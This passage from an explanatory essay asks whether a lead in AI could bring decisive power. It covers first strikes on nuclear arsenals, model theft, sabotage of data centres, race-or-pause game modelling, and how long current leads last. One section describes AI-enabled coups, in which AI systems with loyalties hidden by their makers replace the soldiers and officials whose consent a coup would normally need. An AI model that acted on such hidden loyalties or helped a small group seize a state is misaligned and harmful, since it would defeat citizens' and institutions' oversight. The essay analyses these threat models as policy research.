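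A leader would also have to stop rivals from catching up, and stealing a model can erase a lead of any length overnight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. On a common five-level scale of computer security, companies have reached about level two or three, while only level five would stop the best-equipped states when they are most determined. A thief would still need the computers and skill to run the model and improve it.

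Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a decisive military advantage requires a leap in capability too sudden for rivals to respond to. If AI improved armies gradually, other states would build their own systems and roughly keep up. If they could see early on that a rival's project would eventually dominate them, they could attack the project before it was finished. The new capability would also have to defeat nuclear weapons.

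### A few surviving warheads

A leader that destroyed almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons could still lose several cities. Suppose again that a country has 200 warheads and its enemy destroys each with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
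| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 90% |

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could meet this standard. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and factories run by robots might build thousands of interceptors for each missile. Several imperfect layers can work well together. If a first strike destroyed 95% of the warheads and missile defence stopped 95% of the rest, the chance that none got through would be 61%, which would still leave the attacker a 39% chance of losing at least one city.

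Those probabilities would also be guesses, because nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real target. The leading country would have to risk its own cities on an attack it had tried only in simulations. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed two sceptics of AI-enabled first strikes for a podcast, says they think the lack of rehearsal makes near-certainty extremely hard to reach. They consider cyberattacks on the networks that link leaders to their weapons the most plausible route, since some command bunkers are 700 metres underground.

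A lead in AI could matter a great deal without removing nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its rivals in lesser conflicts while their nuclear weapons still protect them from conquest. A cyberweapon that could shut down a country's power grid might give subnuclear dominance.

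They expect rivals to act before either kind arrives. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project, by hacking its training runs or, if necessary, bombing its data centres. Data centres are large, fixed and hard to hide, which makes them much easier targets than submarines. If the threat is credible, a modest lead is worth less because a rival can take it away. The threat could also start a war that nobody wanted, especially if a state overestimated how close its rival was to dominance.

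Even an overwhelming lead may go unused. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Some people wanted it to. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested a preventive nuclear strike. But the United States had few bombs at first and a war would have been terrible, so American leaders accepted a rival.

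### Taking over a country from inside

A company has no army, so it can hardly defeat a foreign state, but it might gain control of its own government. Kokotajlo imagines a corporation taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some underhand methods, all strengthened by AI, rather than by fighting it. Small groups have often used such methods to gain control of much larger ones.

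In a 2025 paper, Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought explain why AI could make coups easier. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and many coups have failed because they refused. If AI systems did those jobs, a few people who controlled the systems wouldn't need anyone else's consent. The three researchers worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties that their makers have hidden, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

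In a coup, a lead over foreign rivals matters less than a lead over the institutions that would normally resist, such as courts, armies and other companies. A government with the same AI as the plotters could check it for hidden loyalties and defend itself, while one a generation behind might not notice them. A coup could also make a national lead last. Davidson suggests that a group in control of a country could block the sales that spread technology, a step competing companies would never agree to.

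Nobody has yet used AI to seize a state, so these arguments rest on reasoning about what future AI could do. A group attempting this would have to keep its plan secret until it had enough systems in place, and in the meantime it would depend on people who could expose it.

### To race or to pause

What a small lead is worth affects how hard countries try to get one. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that can each race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. When both make the same choice, the one ahead by Δ wins with probability

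P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

If Δ is the logarithm of the ratio of the two countries' capabilities, this is Tullock's formula with m = 1/σ. The researchers describe σ as uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. As σ approaches zero, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, however small the lead.

A country that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on Δ, equivalent to about 16% more capability. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the AI, a catastrophe for both countries. Let C be the harm from that catastrophe, where the value of winning safely is 1. The table gives the results of the paper's formulas for two equally capable countries when the loser of the race gets nothing.

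| σ | Steepness m | Chance that a racing country beats a pausing one | C above which a country pauses if its rival does | C above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 95% | 2.2 | 53 |

With σ at 0.1, both countries race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause. In between, each prefers to do whatever the other does, so they pause if they trust each other and race if they don't. Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is like this middle case. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power must also believe that losing control of it would be disastrous, so both sides should prefer mutual restraint.

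The sharper the contest, the more there is to gain by skipping safety, because the 16% advantage from doing so has more effect on who wins. A modest lead adds another problem. Suppose σ is 0.1 and one country is 22% more capable than the other. The leader will pause to make its AI safe, whatever its rival does, if C is above about 1.4. The follower will pause only if C is above 3.6 and the leader pauses too. For values of C in between, the leader pauses while the follower races, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

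The incentive to race also depends on how much the loser keeps. If losing still left a country with 30% of the value of winning, then at σ = 0.1 the two thresholds for equal countries would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. People who say that a small lead would bring total and lasting power therefore strengthen the incentive to race, whether or not they are right. By contrast, Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that governments that expect an American lead to be temporary need less reassurance to refrain from a preventive attack, because a promise not to threaten them would only have to hold until they caught up.

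The model has only two countries, each chooses once, and the race ends when one succeeds. In reality the loser could finish its own AI later, which would make winning less valuable but add a second risk of catastrophe. Not everyone agrees that uncertainty helps. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives is the main danger, because governments that don't know how far ahead their rivals are may miscalculate.

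### How long leads last now

So far, progress in AI has mostly helped every competitor. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. By that measure, a six-month lead gives a 3.6-fold cost advantage, slightly more than in the slower of the two earlier cases. But a rival that reaches today's best score a year from now will pay only about a thirteenth as much to use a system that good.

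Computing power is harder to copy than ideas. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That is about a 14-fold difference, or nearly four doublings. If capability depended on computing power alone and doubled every four months, China's developers would be about 15 months behind. The comparison covers only two sites, so the gap between the countries could be quite different.

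The best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the best American models, so their developers must be making up part of the difference in computing power some other way. One way is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one American official called this the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that catching up is easier than moving ahead, because followers can copy in this way and the leader gets less from each further increase in computing power and data.

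A follower that relies on distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it may remain a few months behind for as long as the leader keeps improving. A lead that lasts a decade but never exceeds six months gives a company customers and influence, but by the earlier arithmetic, it gives decisive power only if progress becomes much faster or the contest is much steeper than most that people have measured.

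A leader could also make its work harder to copy. A commenter on the forum version of Davidson's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that leaks and spying will decline sharply once AI systems do the research, because no human employees will know the secrets and no human spies can join the team. The commenter also expects a leader's better AI to protect it from hackers. A company could stop distillation by refusing to sell access to its best model, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one and would need a government or very patient investors to fund it instead. Kokotajlo listed this lost revenue among the things that shorten leads, since a project that keeps its innovations to itself may fall behind others that sell theirs.
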